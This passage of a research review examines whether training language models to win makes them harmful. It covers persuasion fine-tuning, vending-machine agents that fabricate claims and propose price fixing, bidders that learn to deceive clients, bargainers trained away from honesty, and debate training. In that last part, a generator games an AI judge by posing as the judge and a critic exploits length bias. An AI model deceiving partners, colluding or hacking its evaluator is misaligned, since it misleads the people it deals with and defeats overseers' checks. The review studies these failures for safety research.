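| Probe | Qwen, untrained → trained | Llama, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, sales | 1.0% → 1.3% | 2.4% → 2.8% |
| Disinformation, elections | 6.1% → 6.8% | 5.0% → 5.7% |
| Populism, elections | 25.3% → 29.7% | 21.9% → 24.4% |
| Disinformation, social media | 2.2% → 4.0% | 6.8% → 5.6% |
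| Unsafe encouragement, social media | 1.7% → 1.7% | 1.1% → 1.3% |

The increase in populism is the most dependable result, since all eight trained copies used more populist language than their untrained model did in either measurement. On social media, disinformation rose in one model and fell in the other, leaving their levels closer together than before training.

### How accurate the probes are

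To validate the probes, El and Zou labelled 100 outputs by hand, ten positive and ten negative for each probe. Four probes agreed with the human labels on 18 of the 20 examples, and the one for unsafe encouragement agreed on 16. They report F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.9 for the first four and 0.75 for unsafe encouragement.

Twenty examples are too few to test each probe for such rare behaviour. The misrepresentation probe made no mistakes on ten honest pitches, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. A rate of 1% would produce about ten false flags in 1,024 pitches, as many as the probe flagged for untrained Qwen (own calculation). False alarms would matter less if they were equally common before and after training, but a change in writing style could change how often they occur.

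It is also unclear whether the probes' errors were false alarms or missed cases. In the published counts, every probe has exactly ten examples that humans labelled positive. For behaviour as rare as unsafe encouragement, someone would have had to read hundreds of posts to find ten. If the ten positives were instead posts that the probe had flagged, the four errors for unsafe encouragement would be false alarms, not missed cases as El and Zou describe them (own inference).

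### Could harmful outputs account for the wins?

Two calculations test whether the harms and the wins fit together. Both are this report's own.

As the previous section showed, one round of copying winners can raise a trait's share from q to at most q(2 − q). For Qwen's social media disinformation, the starting rate q was 1.66%, so the limit is 3.29%. After text feedback, the rate was 4.79%, which is above the limit. If posts with invented figures won 70% of the time, copying winners would have raised the rate only to 2.3%.

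Text feedback isn't pure copying, so its rate can exceed the limit. The additional exercise may have taught the model to write in a livelier, more specific way, or fine-tuning may have made it follow the source less closely. The excess could also be due to chance. With samples of 1,024, one this large would appear about one time in thirteen even if the true rates were exactly at the limit. And if the untrained rate was really 2.70%, as measured in the other experiments, the limit is 5.3% and there is no excess. The calculation gives some reason to suspect that selection wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't prove it.

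The other calculation gives the largest share of the gain in wins that the additional harmful outputs could explain. In the most extreme case, adding a harmful claim turns a certain loss into a certain win, so each additional percentage point of harmful outputs can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point.

After text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 0.32 points and its win rate by 5.93 points. The additional misrepresentation can explain at most about a twentieth of the gain, or about a hundredth if a false claim raises a pitch's chance of winning by 20 points. The trained model's false claims may also have become more persuasive, but all flagged pitches, old and new, would account for only 2.6 points, less than half the gain, even if each went from a certain loss to a certain win.

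In Qwen's campaign statements, by contrast, populism rose by 3.18 points after text feedback and the win rate rose by 3.04. In the extreme case, populism could explain the whole gain, but a more realistic limit is about half of it, because an average statement already wins half its contests. An effect of that size is plausible if simulated voters favour combative language.

Added disinformation could explain at most 42% of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, and none of the gain for Llama's, since disinformation fell there. By contrast, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning, but the excess win rate was only 0.08 points. The rise amounts to only about five pitches, so chance is the simplest explanation.

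Based on these calculations, flagged misrepresentation cannot be the main reason for Llama's sales gains, but populism could plausibly be the main reason for the gains in elections. Both conclusions depend on the probes detecting most of the harm. If many invented features went unflagged, misrepresentation could matter more than the calculations suggest.

### No control for fine-tuning itself

El and Zou list 24 trained copies, one for each combination of two models, three tasks, two training methods and two audiences. All 24 learned from winning outputs rather than randomly chosen or losing ones, so the experiments can't separate the effect of selecting winners from the effect of fine-tuning.

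Such a control would have needed little computing time, since training one copy took one or two hours on a single graphics processor and the whole study took about 75 hours. Almost any company could therefore train a model this way on its own customers' choices, which supports one of the paper's concerns.

Comparing the two audiences partly makes up for the lack of a control. If fine-tuning alone caused the changes, the audience shouldn't matter. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's disinformation rate on social media was 3.97% with the film characters and 2.38% with the demographic profiles. The difference is just large enough to be unlikely by chance (own calculation), which suggests that the audience's choices had some influence. Populism rose with both audiences, which could mean that both liked it or that fine-tuning increases it regardless of the audience.

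One figure in the paper shows gains in performance and increases in harm rising together. Its caption describes the cases as "cherry-picked" and as those where the two seem most closely linked, so the figure isn't evidence of a general relationship. Across all 40 combinations of probe, model, method and audience, the correlation between the excess win rate and the relative change in harm is only 0.14. Without the two large increases in Qwen's social media disinformation, it is −0.10 (own calculation). The data therefore don't support a general rule that larger gains come with more harm, though a link could still exist within a single task, since these correlations combine very different probes.

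### What "emergent misalignment" means here

The paper's subtitle refers to "emergent misalignment", a term better known from a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user, and were surprised to find that the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions too, for example by giving dangerous advice.

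El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment" for harm that appears without anyone asking for it. Their probes check the same kinds of text the models were trained to write: sales pitches, campaign statements and posts. A model that writes more populist speeches after training on voters' choices has changed within its task. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that competitive training makes a model deceptive on other tasks, though readers who know the term from Betley's work could easily assume they do.

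### Criticism and related tests

El and Zou acknowledge several limits and propose using larger and more diverse audiences than 20 personas, reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, and training on real people's choices. The DeepLearning.AI article also calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. There doesn't seem to be a published replication or detailed critique, though a less visible one may exist.

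The closest independent test is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, which the previous section cited for its smaller model. It also trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, to persuade without an opponent. The model played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to convince a simulated juror. It was given a fixed set of evidence, and any claim outside that set counted as a fabrication.

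Both the gain and the harm were much larger than in El and Zou's experiments. With a stubborn juror, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average change in belief from 0.37 to 0.86 and more than quadrupled fabrications per trial. Fabrications also became more frequent when the trained model sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks it hadn't trained on. This is some evidence that fabrication spreads beyond the training task, although both new tasks also involve persuasion.

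The study also found that, in 8,800 conversations, misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief, and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading a juror, after adjusting for the case and the experimental set-up. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, also had a positive association. These are correlations, but they make it more likely that fabrication helped persuade jurors. El and Zou's data can't show the same for sales.

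Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When the experimenters asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. Training a model to recognise fabrications brought its accuracy close to perfect, but it still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

As in El and Zou's experiments, instructions did little to prevent unacceptable behavior. Listing the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced Qwen3-8B's use of unacceptable ones by 14% at first, but the effect faded during training. The model's reasoning sometimes described a tactic as forbidden just before the model used it.

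A direct penalty worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's use of unacceptable tactics by 55%. However, the change in the juror's belief grew by only 26% during training, whereas it had more than doubled without the penalty. When the model first imitated honest arguments written by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the same penalty cut unacceptable tactics by 60.5%, and persuasion still improved by 48.5%. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, so false claims were harder to remove.

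## Deception among agents that bid, bargain and trade

Agents that trade deal with partners whose interests oppose theirs, sometimes the same partners for months, whereas El and Zou's models only wrote for an audience. Four studies from 2026 put language models in simulated markets under increasing pressure to succeed. In one, the agents only had a goal in their prompt. In another, they rewrote their own instructions after seeing their results. In a third, they were trained by reinforcement learning on profit, and in the fourth, agents that went bankrupt were replaced by copies of more profitable ones. If pressure to win causes harm, harm should increase along with success.

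### A year of running vending machines

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation operated by the company Andon Labs. The runs used 13 different models, which the researchers did not train. In a typical run, four agents each operate a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, and is eliminated after ten days of unpaid fees. Its score is its own profit. The agents set prices, order stock, see each other's prices and stock levels, and can send each other money, goods and private emails. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, and neither encourage nor discourage lying or collusion.

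An email counts as misaligned if it contains a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix retail prices, even if it has no effect. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. Undercutting a rival and pooling orders to reach a supplier's minimum don't count as misaligned.

By this definition 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run contained some. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% involved collusion.

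Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the emails and extracted their factual claims, and ordinary code then checked the claims against the simulation's log. Judges from two other model families gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. In the much more limited human check, one author, who had also written the codebook, labelled 50 emails. Sonnet's labels matched the author's on 46 of them but identified only four of the seven that the author considered misaligned (own calculation from the reported rates). Correcting for such errors gives an estimate of 18.7%, with an interval from 6.7% to 55.7%.

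Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. A judge read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims and confirmed intent to deceive in none of them. It confirmed intent in 33 of 87 other misaligned emails, mostly about collusion. It also found 69 emails that looked harmless, although the reasoning showed the agent knowingly misrepresenting something. Summaries leave things out, so these are minimum counts. Excluding the emails with false claims, the misaligned share is 4.4%.

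The records available to the agents depended on the type of claim. Of the false claims, 137 were about payments, which the sender could have looked up in its bank ledger. In 73% of these cases, the sender had read the ledger within the previous simulated day and still got the payment wrong. The recipient could presumably have checked its own ledger too (own inference). Another 70 were about product transfers, which no tool records. The agents could only see current stock.

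Li and colleagues looked for conditions that made misaligned emails more likely. An agent's odds of sending a partner a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the partner's last five emails to it was misaligned. A 10% chance would become about 15.5% (own calculation). The effect also appeared when each agent was compared only with itself. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, but the factor was only 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two judges, and neither of those results rules out zero effect. Falling revenue had no clear effect, though the test covered only 196 emails. Misaligned emails became rarer as the year went on, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

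A model's performance rank didn't predict its rate of misaligned emails. The correlation across 12 models was −0.07, but with so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 would fit the data (own calculation). The ranking also comes from a version of the simulation in which each model runs its business alone. The result therefore suggests that better operators aren't more misaligned, but it doesn't show whether misaligned emails make money for the models that send them. That gap is the study's main weakness as evidence on whether success and harm rise together.

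The misaligned emails may have been part of real business, since agents followed through on 57% of the promises of money or goods in them, compared with 31% in ordinary emails. About 320 promises in ordinary emails went unfulfilled (own calculation), more than the 211 emails with false claims. Some of these promises were probably offers that the other side turned down, but a partner who relied on one of the others would not have received what was promised, even though the email didn't count as misaligned.

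### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues added a way for agents to learn from winning. Two bidders compete for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o picks one after reading what they say. In one example, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements. The client can't check any claim, and the winner doesn't have to deliver the work.

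GPT-4o also plays an auditor that compares each statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with 96% of the client's choices. They agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

After a session, the bidder reads the outcome and the client's feedback, works out why it won or lost, and rewrites its instructions, but its weights don't change. The table shows results over 50 scenarios before and after this revision. "Deceptive turns" contain at least one false claim.

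| Bidder | Win rate, deception not mentioned | Win rate, deception allowed | Deceptive turns, not mentioned | Deceptive turns, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8% → 44% | 12% → 56% | 52% → 68% | 70% → 82% |
| DeepSeek | 4% → 20% | 4% → 24% | 40% → 60% | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi | 2% → 32% | 0% → 30% | 44% → 56% | 64% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 8% → 46% | 64% → 78% | 78% → 86% |
| Grok | 10% → 40% | 10% → 42% | 36% → 48% | 50% → 64% |
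| Gemini | 4% → 36% | 6% → 46% | 54% → 70% | 72% → 82% |

Win rates and deception both rose in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7 (own calculation). Deception had little room to rise, since 84% to 94% of sessions contained a false claim before any revision. The bidders may have learned which false claims to make rather than to make more of them. The client is asked whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so a bidder that learns to promise all of them will win more often (own inference).

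Even after the revision, permission to deceive often didn't help a model win. Qwen's win rate was 12 points higher with permission and Gemini's was 10 points higher, but the other four models' win rates differed by at most four points in either direction.

The low win rates before the revision are hard to interpret, because it isn't clear which opponents the models faced. The tables for single-turn bids, in which each bidder makes one proposal, list one model per row without an opponent. The obvious reading is that each model bid against a copy of itself. The two copies' win rates would then add up to at most 16% for any model (own calculation). They should add up to 100% if the client has to choose one bidder. Either the client rejected both bidders at least 84% of the time, despite being prompted to name a winner, or the models faced some other opponent. The tables for debates over several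 turns name both models, and in those debates the second bidder won between 20% and 94% of the time.

The deception figures have a similar problem. If a session has only one turn, the share of deceptive sessions and the share of deceptive turns must be equal. For one Qwen bidder in single-turn bidding, the reported values are 94% and 72%, so the published formulas can't have produced both. The increases in the table are still informative if the opponent and the counting method stayed the same throughout. But a win rate that starts near zero for unexplained reasons is weak evidence that lying doesn't help an agent win.

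In a test with three models and ten scenarios, where deception was allowed, Ying and colleagues also gave some bidders advice before those bidders revised their instructions. The honesty advice was not to lie, because being caught would ruin the bidder's reputation, and to win by being the best option. With this advice, Gemini won every contest, and the share of deceptive turns fell to about 40% for Gemini and Kimi. However, both models made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without advice. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But the measure counts false claims, so the advised bidders seem to have made more of them in fewer turns, and Gemini can hardly have followed the advice well.

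According to the abstract, honest strategies are fragile outside the setting in which they developed. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won 67% of contests when advised to be honest and 100% when advised to deceive. If each scenario counts once, that is six wins out of nine compared with nine out of nine, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five (own calculation).

Unlike the vending operators, these bidders were mostly aware that they were deceiving. Without advice, Gemini's notes recorded a decision to deceive in 80% of turns. When asked afterwards, the three models recognised all their deceptive statements. After advice to deceive, Gemini and Qwen failed to admit to about 30% of them.

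### Bargainers trained for profit

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had a buyer and a seller haggle over cheap groceries such as a bag of rice. Each has a private price limit. If the buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, any price between those benefits both, and the $1 difference is the surplus they divide. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time. Once the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. If they run out of rounds without a deal, both get nothing.

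The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's limit. An uninformed agent had only a range of possible values for that limit and couldn't check the other side's claims. GPT-5.2, which was given both limits, rated each informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side at its own expense. A score of 2 meant the agent kept quiet about unfavourable facts but didn't mislead anyone.

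Five untrained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side, but gained nothing by it. When only one side knew both limits, the other took most of the surplus, 58% to 70% as the buyer and 62% to 68% as the seller, although game theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agent opened with an extreme offer and the informed one gave way.

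They then trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on its own share of the surplus, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The other side was the same model without training. These are the changes under the information condition used in training, where the trained agent knew both limits:

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour, share of surplus | Change in its own profit, share of surplus | Change in its honesty score |
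|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45 points | +34 points | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46 points | +37 points | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35 points | +31 points | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47 points | +18 points | −0.72 |

Profit rose and honesty fell in all four cases, but the seller whose honesty fell the most gained the least profit. It bargained so hard that its deal rate dropped by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. The average price in the deals it did make was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to buy elsewhere.

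The training reward was in effect a win rate. The model negotiated each case 16 times, and the algorithm rewarded each attempt according to how many of the others it beat on profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained buyers directly on profit. The price shift for these buyers was smaller, at 37 points instead of 45 with GRPO and 40 instead of 46 with CISPO. Their loss of honesty was also smaller, at 0.30 instead of 0.35 with GRPO and 0.18 instead of 0.36 with CISPO. So rewarding wins instead of profit made buyers tougher and less honest. In the image-generation study Pref-GRPO, switching to wins had reduced reward hacking, so the effect of the switch seems to depend on the task.

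It is unclear how much of the drop in honesty came from what the agents said. In a negotiation over salt, the untrained seller wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. After training with CISPO, the seller's first message was just as bland, but it asked for $7.00, and the two sides settled at $6.50, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. If the judge marks agents down for tough offers, the profit and honesty scores partly measure the same behaviour (own inference). Miceli-Barone and colleagues also attribute the problem more to the offers than to the language.

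In another experiment, one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. Prices mostly shifted in the seller's favour, and more negotiations failed. When the model was trained with CISPO and only the buyer knew both sides' price limits, the two sides together captured 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training. Neither side gained the lost surplus, as in the example of two workers who sabotage each other.

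The study's main weakness is its narrow training setup, which used only one small model with its reasoning switched off. The model's partner couldn't learn from a bad deal except when the model bargained with itself. The agents never met the same partner twice, so a reputation for overcharging couldn't hurt them. One model gave all the honesty scores, with no reported check against human raters.

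### Bankruptcy and replacement

The agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) never learn that they are competing. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differ only in their system prompts, answer arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance falls below zero disappears. To replace it, the researchers pick one of the five most profitable agents at random and have a language model rewrite its prompt "with variation". The agents don't communicate, remember earlier rounds or receive any feedback.

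One market fines agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charges one unit for each token of output, roughly a short word, but doesn't penalise mistakes. After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs:

| Market | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

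In the market that charged for tokens, the agents came to use few tokens and became almost useless. An agent that uses 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that uses 160 lasts until its seventeenth (own calculation). The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs, all the final prompts descended from a single founding prompt.

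The harm here was clearly a by-product. No agent knew the rules, so none was scheming, and wrong answers earned no more than right ones. But the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for short answers also selected for errors. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

The row without selection is the kind of control that El and Zou's experiments lacked. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still seemed to rise, from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs this could be chance. Rewriting alone may therefore tend to improve the prompts. Selection for low token use left accuracy 57 percentage points lower than in this group, about twice the 27-point drop from 37% to 10% (own calculation).

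The harm is easy to label, since an answer is either right or wrong, but it isn't deception in the ordinary sense. It is more like selling worthless goods to customers who never inspect them. Under the rules, one market checked every answer and the other paid without checking. The obvious next test would be a market that both charges for tokens and fines errors. Going by the final averages, a careful agent uses 283 more tokens than a silent one and has an error rate 84 percentage points lower, so it would do better once the fine exceeds about 337 units. With the existing fine of 500, the market would have to check about two thirds of the answers for the careful agent to do better (own calculation).

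The experiment's main weakness is that Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task with a well-known link between writing more and answering correctly. The experiment shows that selection can reduce a useful trait along with a costly one, but not how often real markets link traits this way. It also used a single model, whose agents never traded with each other.

### Optimisation, hidden information or starting habits

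The arithmetic markets are the best evidence that optimisation can improve or worsen agents' behaviour. The same selection procedure cut errors from 63% to 6% when the market charged for mistakes and raised them from 63% to 90% when it charged for effort. Optimisation also increased deception among the bidders and lowered the bargainers' honesty scores, but in both studies nobody could detect or punish a lie. Neither study included a market that rewarded honesty, so they can't show whether the same training would have made the agents more honest there.

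The trained bargainers kept most or all of their advantage when both sides knew both limits. The GRPO seller shifted the price by 37 points under full information, slightly more than under the condition it had trained in, and the GRPO buyer kept 31 of its 45 points. If they had made their profits by lying about their limits, the advantage should have disappeared. Most of the gain therefore came from tougher offers, which work against a weak opponent even when there is nothing to conceal. False claims don't need hidden information either, since the vending operators made many about payments that a ledger could have settled.

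Much of the harm comes from habits the models started with. The bidders deceived clients in most sessions before they had learned anything from winning, and the bargainers misled each other before any training. In the vending simulation, different models under the same rules sent between 3.5% and 38.1% misaligned emails, and models from the same company differed from each other more than the companies' averages did. Some of these rates are based on very few emails, but the market alone probably doesn't explain such a wide range.

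A model's honesty can also depend on the role it plays. In the customer-service test KnownLieBench, GPT-5.5 never lied to customers about what they were owed. As a bargainer with better information than its partner, it scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for honesty, which places it among the misleading agents. However, KnownLieBench counts lies about a customer's rights, while the bargaining judge also marks down statements that are misleading but technically true. People, too, commonly consider bluffing about one's lowest price more acceptable than denying someone a refund. A low rate of lying in one role is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be honest in another.

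Of the three explanations, starting habits best explain how much deception there was before any optimisation, and the payoff best explains whether optimisation then increased or reduced it. None of the four studies varied the strength of training and the chance of being caught in the same experiment. To test both in the bargaining setup, researchers could train the same seller with and without random checks on its claims about its limit, and fine it when a check found a false claim. If the seller became less honest only without the checks, the cause would be the profit from unchecked lies. If its honesty fell equally in both groups, training for profit would be making it dishonest even where dishonesty was unprofitable.

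## Debate training, where winning can require being right

In debate training, one model answers a question, another is rewarded for finding errors in the answer, and a judge decides who wins. Most of the judges described so far couldn't check what they read, and most of the opponents had no chance to object. In a debate the opponent can object, so if errors are easy to expose, the first model's best way to win is to give a correct answer.

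### Why lying should lose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate training for questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

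The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but she can follow each objection once someone raises it.

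A debate can settle a question that the judge could not feasibly work through herself. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. Bob says she is wrong, so she has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that number and Alice's additions.

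In complexity theory terms, a judge who can only check one agent's answers can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues show that debate between perfect players extends this to PSPACE, the much larger class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and real judges aren't algorithms.

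The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest agent and a lying agent each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so the judge could trust every pixel it saw.

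Human judges may be less dependable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They argue that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability, and they leave open whether humans meet that threshold.

In a simple model, debate rewards right answers only if the judge accepts valid objections more often than bogus ones. Suppose the critic always objects, and the judge accepts a valid objection with probability s and a bogus one with probability f. A wrong answer then wins with probability 1 − s and a right one with probability 1 − f, so being right raises the chance of winning by s − f (own derivation). If the judge accepts every objection or rejects every one, this difference is zero, and training doesn't reward being right.

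### Debates about stories the judge can't read

In the first experiments with people, debates of one or two turns about hard reading-comprehension questions didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with language models as the debaters. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the story. In the comparison set-up, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

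| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by best-of-n sampling, with another model choosing the most convincing argument. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

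Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the same contrast with actual training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on debates against itself, with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge made them more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

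After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained with. Across the different versions, their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

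Refutation contributed surprisingly little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, gave equally accurate verdicts. These results are good evidence for letting a judge compare both sides, but weak evidence for the refutation mechanism that Irving and colleagues proposed. Debaters in both studies were also assigned an answer to defend, so neither study tested whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

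### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. Here that judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Each debate ran as follows:

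1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

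The two rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques. The baseline left out the critic, so the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the generator for matching the known answer, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declines |
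| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on verified answers. The trained generator also outperformed its judge, which solved 66.7% of these problems by itself.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability after the peak more important than the two extra points, and I think they are right. A developer would use an AI judge mainly for tasks without known answers, where she can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and therefore when to stop training.

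They tracked how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 75% of solutions are right and a judge accepts 95% of all solutions, whether or not they are right, 72.5% of its verdicts are correct but its MCC is zero (own calculation). In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the generator's reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC remained stable for much longer.

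The baseline generator used crude tricks, inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's visible reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic didn't use these tricks late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

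The generator's win rate against its own critic can't show whether either is still improving, so Kenton and colleagues matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither showed clear progress, and there was no sign that the two were adapting to each other in cycles.

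### How solid the two-point gain is

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together. It is also based on three baseline runs and four debate runs, with a single run on verified answers.

The comparison may favour debate in another way. The researchers used the same results to find each run's peak and to measure its height, so luck can inflate the measured peak. A run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances at a lucky peak than one that soon declines (own inference).

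A bigger doubt is that slower training could have postponed reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy under debate levelled off and then held for the rest of the run. A baseline with the same low learning rate and the same number of solutions per batch would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report one (own inference).

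### When the critic hacks the judge

Debate training didn't work without a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The limits also have a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

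Telling the critic to be honest didn't stop it from learning to nitpick. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because agreeing earned it no reward. It nitpicked in the same style as a critic whose prompt told it to attack. In the original proposal no debater has to lie, but a critic rewarded only when the generator loses has an incentive to attack correct solutions.

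In another experiment, the judge couldn't reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, routinely inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, even though neither side argued the way its designers wanted. The generator's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

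Training nonetheless pushed the generator strongly towards correct answers. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level to that of a normally prompted generator. This also happened in the baseline, so it isn't specific to debate. The result suggests that solving the problem was initially an easier way to win than defending a wrong solution.

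### Better answers with a worse judge

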